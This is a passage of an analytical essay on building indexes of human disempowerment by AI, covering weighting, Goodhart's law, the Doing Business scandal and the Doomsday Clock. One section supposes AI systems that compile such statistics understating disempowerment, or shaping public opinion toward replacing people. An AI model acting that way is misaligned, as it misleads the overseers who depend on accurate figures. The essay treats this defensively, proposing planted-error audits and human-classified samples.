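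Ravallion wanted the UN to make its trade-offs explicit. The compiler of a disempowerment index could do so by publishing a similar table, showing, for example, how many hours of human review would offset a fall of one percentage point in workers' share of national income. Readers could judge that trade-off more easily than a weight of 0.3.

### Testing the choices

The OECD recommends that compilers test how much their results depend on such decisions. In its version of *sensitivity analysis*, a computer recalculates the index many times. Each time, it randomly picks a normalisation method, a set of weights and a kind of average, and it may leave out one measure.

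The OECD compared ways of combining measures using the Technology Achievement Index, a UN index of eight measures such as patents, internet access and years of schooling. With equal weights, South Korea ranked 5th out of 23 countries by the arithmetic mean, 16th by the geometric mean, and 9th by a method that doesn't let a high score on one measure offset a low score on another. Finland stayed in the top three, so readers could be confident that it was among the leaders, but South Korea's rank depended mainly on the formula.

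Applied to the two years in the example, the same test gives year A the worse arithmetic mean about 57% of the time if every possible set of weights is equally likely. The data don't settle which year was worse, and an honest compiler would publish the 57% figure alongside the scores of 39 and 33.5.

### The AI Overlord Index

The Bureau of AI already publishes a monthly composite index of AI's growing role. *The AI Overlord Index, November 2026* (2026) put AI's takeover at 40.5 out of 100 in October and projected that human control would end in December 2031. The Bureau works in AI governance and risk management, a business that benefits when people worry about AI. Its index is useful here as an example of method, but it provides little evidence of how much influence people have lost.

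The index combines 12 measures in five parts:

| Part | Example of what it covers | Weight | Score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What AI does on its own | AI agents opened 1.9 million code changes on GitHub in October | 32% | 65.3 | 20.9 |
| What AI can do | Test scores of newly released models | 22% | 51.0 | 11.2 |
| How much we lean on it | One in four American businesses uses AI | 20% | 24.8 | 5.0 |
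| What AI broke | Courts have caught AI-made-up material 2,282 times | 14% | 16.5 | 2.3 |
| Money and compute | Large technology companies spent $202 billion on buildings and machines in a quarter | 12% | 54.3 | 6.5 |

The contributions add up to 45.9. The Bureau then subtracts 5.4 points for AI rules in force, which gives 40.5. With equal weights, the contributions would add up to 42.4 instead of 45.9.

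Several of these measures have no clear connection with human control. Capital spending is an input, and the OECD advises compilers to keep inputs separate from results. The index also rises each time a court catches a lawyer citing a case that an AI system invented, although this is arguably evidence that human oversight works.

On each measure, 0 represents the situation on 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and 100 the point at which AI would "effectively be in charge". Anyone can check the starting point, but the endpoint is the Bureau's own judgement. It is unclear, for example, how many code changes AI agents would have to open before they were in charge of programming. If the Bureau had set the endpoint twice as far from zero on every measure of what AI does on its own, that part of the index would score about 33 instead of 65, and the whole index would be about 31 after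 the discount.

To its credit, the Bureau tested its weights by moving them by up to 10 percentage points, and 80% of the results fell between 37.8 and 43.5. But this range covers only modest changes in the weights. Equal weights would give about 37.4, and moving that one endpoint would take the index much further outside the range. The range therefore greatly understates the uncertainty in the figure of 40.5.

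The discount for rules can also make the published index fall while AI's measured role grows. In January 2026 the score before the discount rose from 33.5 to 34.2, but the published index fell from 30.3 to 30.2 because the Bureau of AI's gauge of rules in force had jumped from 31.7 to 39.0. It is reasonable to count rules, since they are a form of human control, but a law can come into force long before companies change what they do. Fortunately, the Bureau publishes the figures both before and after the discount.

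The projected date for the end of human control assumes that the index keeps rising at the past year's pace. The index rose by 11.5 points in the year to October 2026 and had 59.5 points left to go, so it would reach 100 in about 5.2 years. A month earlier the yearly rise had been 11.9 points, which put the date in November 2031. Because the yearly rise had slowed, October's projected date was later than September's, even though the index reached a new high.

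The same method gives very different dates when applied to earlier months. In November 2024 the index stood at 8.9 and had risen by 4.8 points in a year, which would have put the end of human control in 2043. By October 2025 it had risen by another 20.1 points, and the date would have been April 2029. Part of that acceleration may have come from a change in the data. In January 2025 the Bureau added figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many AI models, and the index rose by 3.5 points that month.

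There is an even more basic problem with the projection. In all 13 months for which the Bureau lists the figures, the published index matches

I = B × (1 − 0.3 × R / 100)

where B is the score before the discount and R is the gauge of rules. In October R was 39.2. With the same rules in force, the index would stand at only 88.2 even if AI were fully in charge on every measure. Unless the rules disappeared, or the Bureau allowed scores above 100, the index could never reach the value that defines the end of human control.

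### Weights from a panel

Compilers can instead ask a panel of experts to choose the weights. In the simplest version, each expert distributes a fixed number of points among the measures. The OECD warns that people find this hard with more than about 10 or 12 measures. Experts may also give the most points to measures of urgent problems, even if other measures are more important to the concept.

Kim and colleagues have a more elaborate plan for their AI Power Disparity Index. So far they have mainly completed the OECD's first step, the framework, in which a company's resources are the *bases* of its power and the ways it uses them are the *means*. The *scope* is the range of other people's behaviour that the company can affect, and the *degree* is how likely it is to succeed in affecting it. A panel would then decide the form and content of the index, which must include the weights if the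 index is a composite.

The panel would use the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own over several rounds. Anonymity makes it harder for a famous or forceful member to dominate. Kim and colleagues would invite AI researchers, economists, policymakers, civil society groups and technology companies. Including the companies would bring in people who know the industry, but it would also give the companies a say in how their own power is measured.

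Several rounds of discussion can correct factual mistakes but may not resolve a disagreement about values. Suppose half of a panel wants weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in the earlier example, and the other half wants 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. Averaging the two sets gives 0.35, 0.45 and 0.2, so year A scores 31.5 and year B scores 31.25. The published index would show almost no change, even though half of the panel thinks people clearly regained influence between the two years and the other half thinks they clearly lost it.

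Kim and colleagues try to meet Baldwin's objection to single numbers by including several dimensions of power in the index. This helps the compilers avoid overlooking any of them, but readers cannot distinguish the dimensions in the final figure unless the compilers also publish them separately.

### If the measures move together

The best defence of a composite index is that weights hardly matter when its components move together, as they do for global mean temperature. The AI Overlord Index partly supports this defence. Its total before the discount rose by 1.1 points in October 2026 with the Bureau of AI's weights, and would have risen by the same amount with equal weights. The direction and size of the change therefore depended less on the weights than the level did, much as temperature anomalies are more reliable than absolute temperatures. But two of the five parts fell slightly that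 month and one did not move, so someone who cared only about how much people rely on AI and the damage it does would have seen a small improvement.

*Factor analysis* is a way to test whether measures move together. It treats each measure as the sum of a common factor and something of its own:

xᵢ = λᵢF + eᵢ

Here F is the common factor, λᵢ is how strongly measure i follows it, and eᵢ is the part specific to that measure. The equation closely resembles the one for a warming signal at different places on Earth. Analysts do not observe F directly, so they estimate it from the correlations between the measures.

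Many people who compile indexes use principal components analysis, which finds the combination of measures that accounts for as much of their variation as possible. If three measures all have the same correlation r with one another, and r is zero or positive, the best combination accounts for (1 + 2r) / 3 of the total variation. That is 87% when r is 0.8, so a single number would lose little, but only 33% when r is 0, so the number would summarize the measures no better than any one of them.

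The OECD analysed the eight measures in the Technology Achievement Index across 23 countries. The best single combination of the measures accounted for 42% of the variation among the countries, and it took four combinations to reach 87%. Countries with many patents, for example, did not tend to have more internet access. "Technology achievement" was therefore closer to four separate things than to one, although the UN published it as a single score.

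The test would need far more data on AI disempowerment than anyone has. Rules of thumb for the number of observations needed range from three per measure to at least 200 in total. Researchers could collect enough observations fastest by comparing many countries, but hardly any country publishes figures for delegation or oversight.

If the three measures were highly correlated, the index would depend little on its weights, but it would also be least needed. The labour share alone would show almost the same thing, and governments already publish it. Averaging the measures would still help to reduce the errors in each one.

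Two measures can also be correlated without a common cause, simply because both are rising. Almost anything that has grown steadily since 2022, such as the number of retired people, would have a high correlation with AI use. Suppose delegation scores 10, 22, 30, 42 and 50 over five years, while the oversight gap scores 10, 18, 30, 38 and 50. Their correlation is 0.99, and a factor analysis would attribute almost all of their variation to one factor. But delegation rose by 12, 8, 12 and 8 points, while the oversight gap rose by 8, 12, 8 and 12. Whenever one rose faster than usual, the other rose more slowly, so the correlation between their yearly changes is −1.

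Analysts should therefore compare changes, or remove the trend from each series first. Even a correlation between changes would not prove that AI was the cause. A recession, for example, might increase both delegation and the oversight gap by leading firms to hand more decisions to AI and cut the staff who review them.

Better evidence would come from a change that affected AI use in some places and not in others. If one state made it much harder for firms to use AI agents and a similar neighbouring state did not, economists could compare how delegation, pay and oversight changed in each. If all three improved in the first state relative to the second, that would support a common cause. The economists would have to wait long enough for pay to respond, which may take years, whereas firms can change how much they delegate within weeks. An analysis that compared the measures only over the same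 months could miss the connection.

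## What happens when the number becomes a target

An index can track human influence closely for years, then stop tracking it once companies and governments try to improve their scores. The economist Charles Goodhart described this problem in a 1975 paper on monetary policy. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, quote his claim that a pattern in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Goodhart's law* is better known in a later, simpler form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

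The American psychologist Donald Campbell made a similar argument at about the same time, in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976). He argued that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". He gave the example of school tests. Test scores are a useful sign of what pupils know under normal teaching, but when teachers start to aim at the scores, the scores become less informative and the teaching gets worse.

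Under *Campbell's law*, making a number a target can damage what the number is meant to measure, as well as the measurement itself. Suppose a company has to reach 95% oversight coverage and moves its best engineers from security work to approving routine requests. Its coverage figure is now a worse measure of human control, and the company also has less control than before.

### Four ways for a measure to fail

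Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways in which the relationship between a measure and a goal can break down.

*Regressional* Goodhart comes from error in the measure. If a measure M equals the goal G plus random error, the highest scores tend to include a large positive error. Suppose a government wants to copy the companies with the most human control over their AI. Real control averages 50 with a standard deviation of 10, and the error also has a standard deviation of 10. Companies that score 80 then have real control of 65 on average. Choosing high scorers still helps, since 65 is well above average, but their real control tends to be lower than their scores.

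The effect is stronger if very large errors are common. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the case where errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's. In that case, the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the top scores, so the government would do better to avoid the very highest scorers.

*Extremal* Goodhart happens when someone pushes a measure beyond the range in which it worked. In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. At those rates, a company that had fresh reviewers check 40% of requests would stop about 6.8% of dangerous commands (0.4 × 17%). If it raised coverage to 100% by using tired reviewers, it would be less safe, because it would stop only about 5%.

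*Causal* Goodhart occurs when someone changes a measure without changing what made it informative. Firms that need workers usually have to pay them well and listen to them, so the labour share may rise and fall with workers' influence. A government that noticed this might subsidise firms to keep staff they no longer needed. The labour share would rise, but those workers would gain no bargaining power because firms could still do without them.

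In *adversarial* Goodhart, someone with different aims exploits the measure. According to a story that may not be true, British officials in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to kill. If a regulator taxed companies on their delegation share, the companies could invent trivial decisions for their staff to make in order to lower it.

### Why temperature is hard to manipulate

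Governments have had a temperature target since 2010, and global mean temperature is still a good measure of warming. One reason is that polluters do not supply the data. If a coal company secretly cooled one weather station by 5 °C, a plain average of 10,000 stations would fall by 0.0005 °C, and a comparison with nearby stations would expose the fraud. A country that understates its emissions or a firm that relabels its coal plant does not change how much the surface warms.

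Solar geoengineering is the exception. Aircraft could release particles high in the atmosphere to reflect some sunlight into space. According to Forster and colleagues' figures, the Earth currently radiates roughly 1.4 watts per square metre more for each degree of warming. To cool the surface by 1 °C, the particles would therefore need to reduce absorbed sunlight by about 1.4 watts per square metre, or 0.6% of the roughly 240 that the Earth absorbs. Forster and colleagues estimate that ordinary aerosol pollution already has about two-thirds of that effect.

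The CO₂ would remain, so the oceans would keep getting more acidic. The particles would fall out of the atmosphere within a few years, so if the flights stopped, much of the hidden warming would soon return. A government that had promised only to stay below 1.5 °C could still say it had kept its promise. This would be a causal Goodhart effect, because temperature would no longer follow emissions. The cooling would be real, though, and people would experience fewer very hot days.

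### The Doing Business index

Social statistics are much easier to manipulate, as the World Bank discovered with *Doing Business*, an annual ranking of how easy it was to run a small or medium-sized company in each country. Governments had an additional reason to care about the Bank's opinion because it lends to them.

*Doing Business* (Alfaro, Auerbach and colleagues, 2021), a review by six outside economists, describes how the scoring worked. The World Bank's staff asked local lawyers, accountants and other experts how the rules would apply to an imaginary firm, which for taxes was a maker of ceramic flower pots with 60 employees. The staff put 41 measures on a scale from 0 to 100 by min-max normalisation, averaged them into ten topics, and averaged the topics with equal weights. On average, about seven experts per country covered each topic, but in 14% of cases only one or two did.

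The scores mostly described the law on paper. The Bank also ran Enterprise Surveys, which asked business owners about their experience. Across countries, the two sources' figures for the time needed to start a business were almost uncorrelated.

David Cameron, Narendra Modi and Vladimir Putin all set national targets based on the World Bank's Doing Business ranking, according to Electronic Payments International. The Bank also made some loans conditional on a better rank. Alfaro and colleagues say that some countries made useful reforms, while others raised their rank with little effort by adjusting minor technical rules. Bank staff believed that officials in several countries had told the experts surveyed for the ranking what to answer. The Bank also sold governments advice on how to improve their scores, which gave it a financial interest in the results.

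An independent panel recommended in 2013 that the Bank drop the ranking. The Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, had just called rankings part of the report's success (Pryke and Davies, 2013, *A clean break from Doing Business rankings*). The Bank kept the ranking, arguing that it attracted interest and started conversations about policy.

*Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021), written by lawyers the Bank had hired, describes what happened next. In 2017 the Bank was trying to raise capital from its member governments, including China, whose officials had complained about the country's rank of 78th. The final draft put China 85th, because countries with similar scores had improved more. Kim's aides had the staff test adding Hong Kong's data to China's, which would have raised China to 70th. Kristalina Georgieva,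 then the Bank's chief executive, rejected this for political reasons. Using only the better of Beijing's and Shanghai's results would have helped other countries too.

In the end, the staff looked for data points where they could defend a different judgement, and changed three of them. China's score rose by nearly one point out of 100, which moved it up seven places, back to 78th. Machen and colleagues concluded that Georgieva had put pressure on the staff, a finding she strongly denied, according to the South China Morning Post's *World Bank review finds ‘pattern of government interference’ in scrapped ‘Doing Business’*. They found no proof that Kim had ordered improper changes and did not accuse Chinese officials of misconduct.

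Two years later, staff changed the data for Saudi Arabia, a major buyer of the Bank's advice, so that the kingdom would replace Jordan as the most improved country. A senior Bank official also had the staff withhold credit for reforms in Azerbaijan, whose government he suspected of influencing the experts, although the staff had checked most of the data and found them accurate. In an internal audit, nine of the 15 staff members said they had felt pressure to manipulate data, and eight of the nine had complied.

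Staff reported the irregularities in June 2020, and the Bank corrected the rankings that December. The corrections put China 85th and Azerbaijan among the ten most improved countries, according to BloombergQuint's *World Bank Corrects Country Rankings After Probe of Altered Data*. The Bank ended Doing Business on 16 September 2021 (World Bank, 2021). Alfaro and colleagues had advised it to keep collecting the data but to drop the overall index and ranking, which they thought invited interference.

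Forum New Economy's *Rethinking the World Bank's Doing Business Index* (2022) reports that plans for a successor promised a better balance between the interests of businesses and the public. The Bank published the first edition of that successor, *Business Ready*, in October 2024. It has separate scores for ten topics and for three "pillars": the rules, the public services that support businesses, and how well both work in practice. It includes surveys of real firms. It has no overall ranking, so governments no longer have a single position to lobby for, though a minister can still compare one topic score with a neighbouring country's.

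### Moving the AI measures

A company could improve its scores on delegation and oversight without giving anyone more influence. Suppose a bank's AI makes 10,000 lending decisions a month and its staff make 1,000, so the delegation share is 91%. If the bank counted the 20 lending policies the AI applies instead of its individual decisions, the share would fall to 2%. If the bank instead recorded each loan handled by staff as 11 decisions, such as checking the applicant's identity and confirming her income, the share would fall to 48%.

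The bank could improve its scores even more easily with nominal sign-offs. It could pay one clerk to approve all 10,000 of the AI's decisions, though she would have less than a minute for each even if she did nothing else. If the compiler treated whoever gave final approval as the decision-maker, the bank would have perfect scores on two measures, with a delegation share of zero and oversight coverage of 100%.

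One firm can hardly change a country's labour share, but it can easily reclassify its own income. Suppose a company has $10 million of income, pays its staff $3 million, and leaves $7 million for its two owners. If the owners take $3 million of their share as salaries, the company's labour share doubles from 30% to 60%, although the staff earn no more. Owners often choose between salaries and dividends based on tax rates, so a change in those rates could move the national figure. A government could also redefine pay. If AI companies paid citizens a yearly fee for using their data, a minister might want statisticians to count it as income from work, even though the recipients would be doing no work that they could withhold.

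A government can also game an index that gives credit for regulation, as the AI Overlord Index does, by passing a law and never funding inspectors. If that index's gauge of rules had been 60 in October 2026 instead of 39, its score would have been about 3 points lower, enough to offset three months of growth at the past year's pace. Doing Business shows how much the law on paper can differ from what businesses experience.

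AI companies have reasons to push the figures in both directions. They would like regulators to see low delegation and high oversight, but they may tell investors how much their systems do alone. Governments that want AI investment would prefer to report that people are in control, while campaigners and risk consultants benefit from alarming numbers. The people who compile the index want attention for it. Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to create a similar problem, because the more value a rule sacrifices, the more companies gain by getting round it.

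### When AI helps to do the measuring

AI may come to produce the statistics about disempowerment and advise the people who read them, whereas global warming does not lead anyone to misread a thermometer. Claude models have already classified the conversations in Anthropic's studies and rated the tasks for the Agent Delegability Index. Kulveit and colleagues expect politicians to rely increasingly on AI for advice on what laws to pass, and even on what the law is. They add that human review of AI decisions may itself depend on AI. A minister might ask one AI system whether to worry about a figure that another compiled.

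If AI made the figure too low by the same amount every year, the trend would still be correct. A bias that grew with AI's role would be much more serious. Suppose D is the true level of disempowerment, from 0 to 1, and AI compiles the same fraction D of the statistics. If the part that AI compiles understates the truth by a fraction b, the published figure is

M = D(1 − bD)

With b = 0.8, the published figure peaks at 0.31 when the true level is about 0.63, then falls as the true level keeps rising. A published figure of 0.2 could therefore mean that people had lost a quarter of their influence or all of it.

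Nobody has shown that AI has such a bias, and 0.8 is an extreme value. But the bias could arise without AI deceiving anyone. A model might classify a decision as human whenever a person clicked "approve", and such clicks could become more common as AI took over more work.

Even an accurate figure would achieve little if AI had made people less concerned about disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies with a growing share of the economy could use their money to shape public opinion in favour of replacing people. They recommend monitoring how deployed AI systems influence their users. A survey of public concern would not solve this problem, because AI would have influenced the respondents too.

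Excluding AI from the work would also have a drawback, since nobody can read a million conversations. A statistical office could instead let AI classify most of the data and have people classify a random sample without seeing the AI's answers. With a sample of 400, people could estimate a share to within about five percentage points, which is precise enough to reveal a large bias in the AI's classifications. The office would have to keep employing people who could classify conversations without AI.

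### Possible defences

Audits are the most obvious defence, but confirming that the clerk approved a loan doesn't show whether she thought about it. Planting errors to see whether she catches them would be a better test. Auditors also need to be independent of the managers at the organisation that compiles the number. The World Bank's *Data Integrity in Production Process of the Doing Business Report Assurance Review* describes three layers of data review, but these did not prevent the changes that senior people wanted. Alfaro and colleagues recommended publishing each expert's answers anonymously, along with the code that combined them, so that outsiders could recalculate the scores.

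Independent data would make false claims easier to detect. The World Bank already had such data in its Enterprise Surveys. For AI, an investigator could compare the number of decisions a bank says its staff reviewed with the number of staff on its payroll. Reviewing 10,000 decisions a month at ten minutes each takes about ten full-time employees, so a bank with one clerk could not have done it.

Using several measures can also help. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, notes that if reading and arithmetic each make up half of a school's score, science doesn't affect the score. Even a crude measure of science would give the school a reason to keep teaching it. But extra measures help less if the same trick works on all of them, since pupils who cheat on one test can cheat on the others. The measures of delegation and oversight have this weakness, because the clerk's sign-offs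 improve both.

A compiler could keep some components secret, or choose them after the year had ended, so that companies would not know which figures to manipulate. Manheim warns that people gradually work out what a secret measure contains, and that choosing components afterwards can seem unfair and allow new forms of corruption. In Doing Business, for example, the senior official who distrusted Azerbaijan's data learned in 2019 that a planned change to one topic would lower the country's score, and he introduced the change within weeks instead of waiting for a later edition.

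Choosing the components by public lottery would limit this kind of favouritism. But if the components changed every year, nobody could use the index to tell whether people had less influence than ten years earlier, which is the main reason to publish it.

Regulators could instead set a minimum standard and give no reward for exceeding it. But Manheim notes that limits can become targets too. When a regulator capped the hours that airline crews could work, airlines tried to schedule crews as close to the cap as possible.

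### A number without consequences

Companies would have much less reason to manipulate a number that carried no rewards or penalties, but keeping it that way would be difficult. Manheim describes a British reading test that researchers found useful for identifying young children who needed help. Officials soon began using it to judge teachers and schools.

A number worth compiling would affect votes, investment or research, so somebody would have a reason to change it. If a company's fine depends on its own oversight coverage, for example, hiring a clerk to raise that coverage may pay for itself. A statistical office can limit how much any one company gains this way by keeping each company's data confidential and publishing only a national average. A company that accounts for 1% of AI decisions could then raise the average by at most one percentage point. This protection would be weaker if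 a few AI companies supplied most of the data.

Governments tax or limit emissions, but they monitor the temperature to see whether warming is slowing. An AI regulator could similarly require human review and penalise companies that skipped it, while a separate office tested how many planted errors reviewers caught. If review became more common but reviewers caught no more errors, the regulator would know the rule was not working.

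A number that nobody uses yet can become valuable later. Scientists can compare today's temperature with the average for 1850–1900 because people recorded the weather then, long before governments set targets for warming. Researchers in 2050 will not be able to test whether the hospitals of 2026 could have managed without their AI systems.

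## What a single number offers over a set of indicators

A statistical office with good data on delegation, pay and oversight would still have to decide whether to publish one headline figure or a set of indicators. Economists have argued about this choice for decades. Many people treat gross national product (GNP), or the closely related GDP, as a measure of how well a country is doing, although both measure only economic activity.

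### A rival to GNP

The Human Development Index began as an attempt to compete with GNP. Mahbub ul Haq, a Pakistani economist and former finance minister, launched the UN's annual Human Development Reports in 1990, with many tables on schooling, health and other aspects of people's lives. The economist Amartya Sen, who had known Haq since they were students at Cambridge, described the origin of the index in The Independent's 1998 obituary of Haq.

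At first Haq was unsure about such a crude index. He came to believe that a set of tables could never displace GNP, because readers who wanted a summary would still go back to GNP. He told Sen they needed a measure "of the same level of vulgarity as the GNP - just one number", but one that took more account of people's lives. Sen thought a single number was coarse, according to Harvard Magazine's *Amartya Sen proposes a measure of poverty that looks beyond income*, but Haq persuaded him and he helped design the index. Haq also hoped the index would lead readers to the tables.

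Crude numbers such as test scores, investment and user counts already track how far AI has advanced, but none of them measures how much influence people have kept. If researchers published only a long set of tables about disempowerment, a busy minister might instead judge AI by what it adds to GDP, which *Counting What Counts* (2026), by the UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, calls myopic. By Haq's reasoning, a disempowerment index only has to be better than the number people would use without it, even if it is not a good measure of human power.

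### Grades that changed laws

A famous number is of little use if governments ignore it. Evidence that they respond comes from the US State Department's annual report on human trafficking, first published in 2001. The department grades each government's efforts to stop trafficking, from Tier 1, the best, to Tier 3. In 2004 it added a watch list between Tiers 2 and 3.

*Politics by Number* (Kelley and Simmons, 2015) examined when countries criminalised all forms of human trafficking. In any given year between 2000 and 2011, countries included in the US Trafficking in Persons Report were 3.6 to 3.9 times as likely to do so as countries outside it. The comparison controls for factors such as civil liberties, neighbouring countries' laws and the share of women in parliament.

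Countries with bad grades were the most likely to act. Compared with countries outside the report, those in Tier 2 were 1.7 to 1.9 times as likely to pass a law, and those on the watch list were 4.6 to 4.9 times as likely. Countries were also about twice as likely to act three years after they first fell to the watch list or below. When Pakistan left the watch list, its interior ministry said this had improved the country's international standing.

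Kelley and Simmons found little sign that the department had listed or shamed countries that were about to act anyway. Countries with bad grades tended to have more corruption and weaker civil liberties, which should have made new laws less likely. Kelley and Simmons still caution that their statistics cannot prove the grades caused the laws. The study also provides less evidence about trafficking itself than about laws, because a government can pass a law and never enforce it, as *Doing Business* showed.

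The effect probably depends on who publishes the grades. The United States could cut aid to countries with bad grades, although it rarely did, and even countries that received no American aid responded to being in the report. A research institute would have less status, so ministers could more easily ignore its figures. A government on the watch list also knows that it has fallen below an acceptable standard, which it might not be able to tell from a composite index score of 40.5.

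### Choosing without an index

In *On dashboards and indicators* (2026), the economist Marc Fleurbaey argues that officials who use a dashboard of indicators to make decisions have to construct an index for themselves. Consistent decisions reflect a ranking of the possible outcomes, and a number could represent that ranking.

Suppose a minister has $100 million and can spend it either on people to review AI decisions or on helping workers who have lost their jobs to AI. Whichever she chooses, she has decided how much weight to give each. If she used a published index, parliament could see those weights and argue about them, whereas with a set of separate indicators, possibly no one, including the minister, would know what they were.

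This is a good reason for the minister to state her weights, but not for every country or party to use the same ones. Fleurbaey, too, thinks a society whose members disagree about justice cannot settle on one index, and that each reasonable school of thought should have its own. In the earlier example, averaging the divided panel's weights hid its disagreement. Two separate indexes, one falling from 39 to 33.5 and the other rising from 24 to 29, would have shown readers what the disagreement was about.

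### A speed limit for AI training

One number can also help people agree on a goal, as governments did with the 2 °C limit. In *The 0.2 OOMs/year target*, Nardo (2023) proposed an equivalent goal for AI, to hold growth in the computation used to train AI models to 0.2 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year until 2050. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so this means growth of about 58% a year.

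In year Y, the largest training run that the target allows is f(Y), where

log₁₀ f(Y) = 24 + 0.2 × (Y − 2022)

The unit of f is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. The limit was therefore 10²⁴ FLOPs in 2022 and is about 6.3 × 10²⁴ in 2026. It rises by a factor of 100 every decade. When Nardo wrote, the compute used in training runs was growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, which would have multiplied it by 100,000 in a decade.

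Nardo argued that the 2 °C limit had given governments, companies and individuals a clear goal that they could support for different reasons and pursue with different policies. The AI target is therefore not tied to any particular policy or justification. Nardo expected slower AI growth to cost little, because the economy needs five to ten years to adapt to a change as large as ChatGPT. The starting date was also deliberate, because a limit measured from the level AI had reached when governments signed an agreement would have given those that wanted a looser limit a reason to delay.

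The target was very strict from the beginning. OpenAI had released GPT-4 about two weeks earlier, after training it with an estimated 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOPs. That was about 18 times the limit for 2023, and the target would have required OpenAI to wait until March 2029.

Measuring compliance would be difficult. Nardo suggested that if a new method reached the same test score with 1/r of the computation, regulators should multiply that method's FLOPs by r. But a method might be twice as efficient for translation and five times as efficient for programming, so the same training run could be within the limit by one test and over it by another. Nardo left the choice of measure "intentionally ambiguous", which might make the target easier to support but would let two governments with very different policies both say they were meeting it.

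A more basic objection is that the target limits an input and does not measure disempowerment. A government could meet it and still let one permitted model decide every benefit claim and planning application in the country. A carbon budget also limits an input, but scientists can estimate how much warming each billion tonnes of CO₂ causes. Nobody can estimate how much influence people lose when training runs become ten times larger. The target might slow AI enough for institutions to adapt, but checking whether they had adapted would require other measures.

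### What a sum hides

In 2009 a French government commission led by the economists Joseph Stiglitz, Amartya Sen and Jean-Paul Fitoussi used a car's dashboard to show the danger of adding unlike quantities. A driver who saw only the sum of speed and remaining petrol would not know whether to slow down or fill up. A disempowerment index has the same problem. If it rose from 40 to 45, a government could not tell from the index whether people had stopped checking AI decisions or workers were losing income, and it would respond differently to each.

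The commission also criticised composite indexes in general because their compilers usually publish the weights but seldom explain or defend the moral judgements behind them. But it admitted that large dashboards lack the appeal of a single headline figure, and it asked statistical offices to publish enough data for others to build their own summary measures. The chairs of a later group that continued the commission's work went further, writing in an OECD publication that no single metric would ever be a good measure of a country's health, even if one looked only at its economy.

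Sen helped create the Human Development Index, the best-known alternative to GNP, but he also became a well-known critic of single numbers. In *A Decade of Human Development*, Sen (2000) described himself as perhaps the index's principal author and warned that it would be "a great mistake" to concentrate too much on it. He thought the Human Development Reports were valuable mainly because they drew attention to many aspects of life at once. According to Harvard Magazine, he later called the index a kind of appetizer for the reports' tables.

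Governments are still divided over whether to use a single number. The UN expert group, which includes Stiglitz, proposed 31 indicators in May 2026. It acknowledged that when some indicators improve and others get worse, a dashboard does not show whether a country is better off overall. It therefore recommended developing a small number of headline figures, but its members could not agree on any. One option was household income, adjusted downwards in countries with high inequality. By September, governments and others had sent more than 160 contributions to the next stage of the process. Some wanted no headline number, some wanted a few, and others wanted one composite index (United Nations, 2026). Talks resumed in November.

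Climate scientists have avoided much of this dispute because they do not need a composite. ICOS's *Earth’s climate is increasingly out of balance* (2026) lists the indicators that the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN's weather agency, publishes beside global temperature: greenhouse gases, ocean heat, sea level, ocean acidity, sea ice and glaciers. In March 2026 the WMO added the Earth's energy imbalance to these key indicators, according to its *Earth’s climate swings increasingly out of balance*. It reports each measurement in its own unit rather than averaging degrees of warming with millimetres of sea level. Temperature is the best known of these measurements, and Victor and Kennel's "vital signs" have a place beside it.

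A statistical office could copy this arrangement for AI by choosing one measured component as its headline figure instead of adding several together. It might report the share of planted errors that human reviewers catch, with delegation and the labour share beside it. Readers would understand what a fall from 60% to 40% meant. But this choice would be harder to defend than the choice of temperature, because nobody knows how closely reviewers' performance is linked to the other ways people could lose influence.

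*Tracking AI Influence*, a public website, already shows indicators of gradual disempowerment side by side. It gathers measures of AI's growing role in the economy, culture and society, along with recent news, and presents them as signs that people may be losing influence. This inference has the same problem as the delegation share, because AI can do more while people keep control of it.

### Numbers that experts choose

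Some well-known numbers are set by expert judgment rather than by a formula. The Doomsday Clock, which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* created in 1947, represents the danger of a global catastrophe as the time left until midnight. Specialists in nuclear risk, climate change and new technologies now set it every year, after consulting a board of sponsors that includes eight Nobel laureates.

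The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists set the Doomsday Clock at 85 seconds to midnight on 27 January 2026, four seconds closer than a year earlier and the closest it has ever been (*It is now 85 seconds to midnight*, 2026). Its reasons included more aggressive behaviour by the major powers, the approaching end of the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, record CO₂ levels, and the use of AI in defence. UChicago News' *Doomsday Clock ticks down to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026* (2026) explains that the hands move according to whether people have taken steps to deal with such threats.

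Experts can consider dangers that no statistical series covers. For example, the *Bulletin*'s specialists considered mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of ordinary biological molecules, which might spread through ecosystems unchecked. A formula designed ten years ago would probably not have included them. A panel on disempowerment could similarly respond to news that a government had stopped training officials to decide cases without AI. It could also ignore an improvement in oversight coverage that came from one clerk approving 10,000 decisions a month.

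But outsiders cannot recalculate the Doomsday Clock or find out how much each threat contributed to the four-second change. Nor does a change of four seconds from 89, about 4.5%, mean that the world became 4.5% more dangerous. Settings from different decades are also hard to compare because different people chose them. And a panel that meets rarely can miss a crisis. The clock stood at seven minutes to midnight throughout the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war.

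The AI Overlord Index is calculated by formula, but it still depends heavily on the Bureau of AI's opinion of what it would mean for AI to be in charge. Because the Bureau publishes its method, a critic can change that assumption and see how far the index moves, whereas someone who disagrees with the Doomsday Clock can only propose a different time.

### What forecasters need

If forecasters predict whether the Doomsday Clock will be less than 60 seconds from midnight in January 2030, anyone will be able to look up whether they were right. But they would be predicting what a panel will announce, which may not match the danger. A useful question about disempowerment has to be easy to settle and informative about people's influence.

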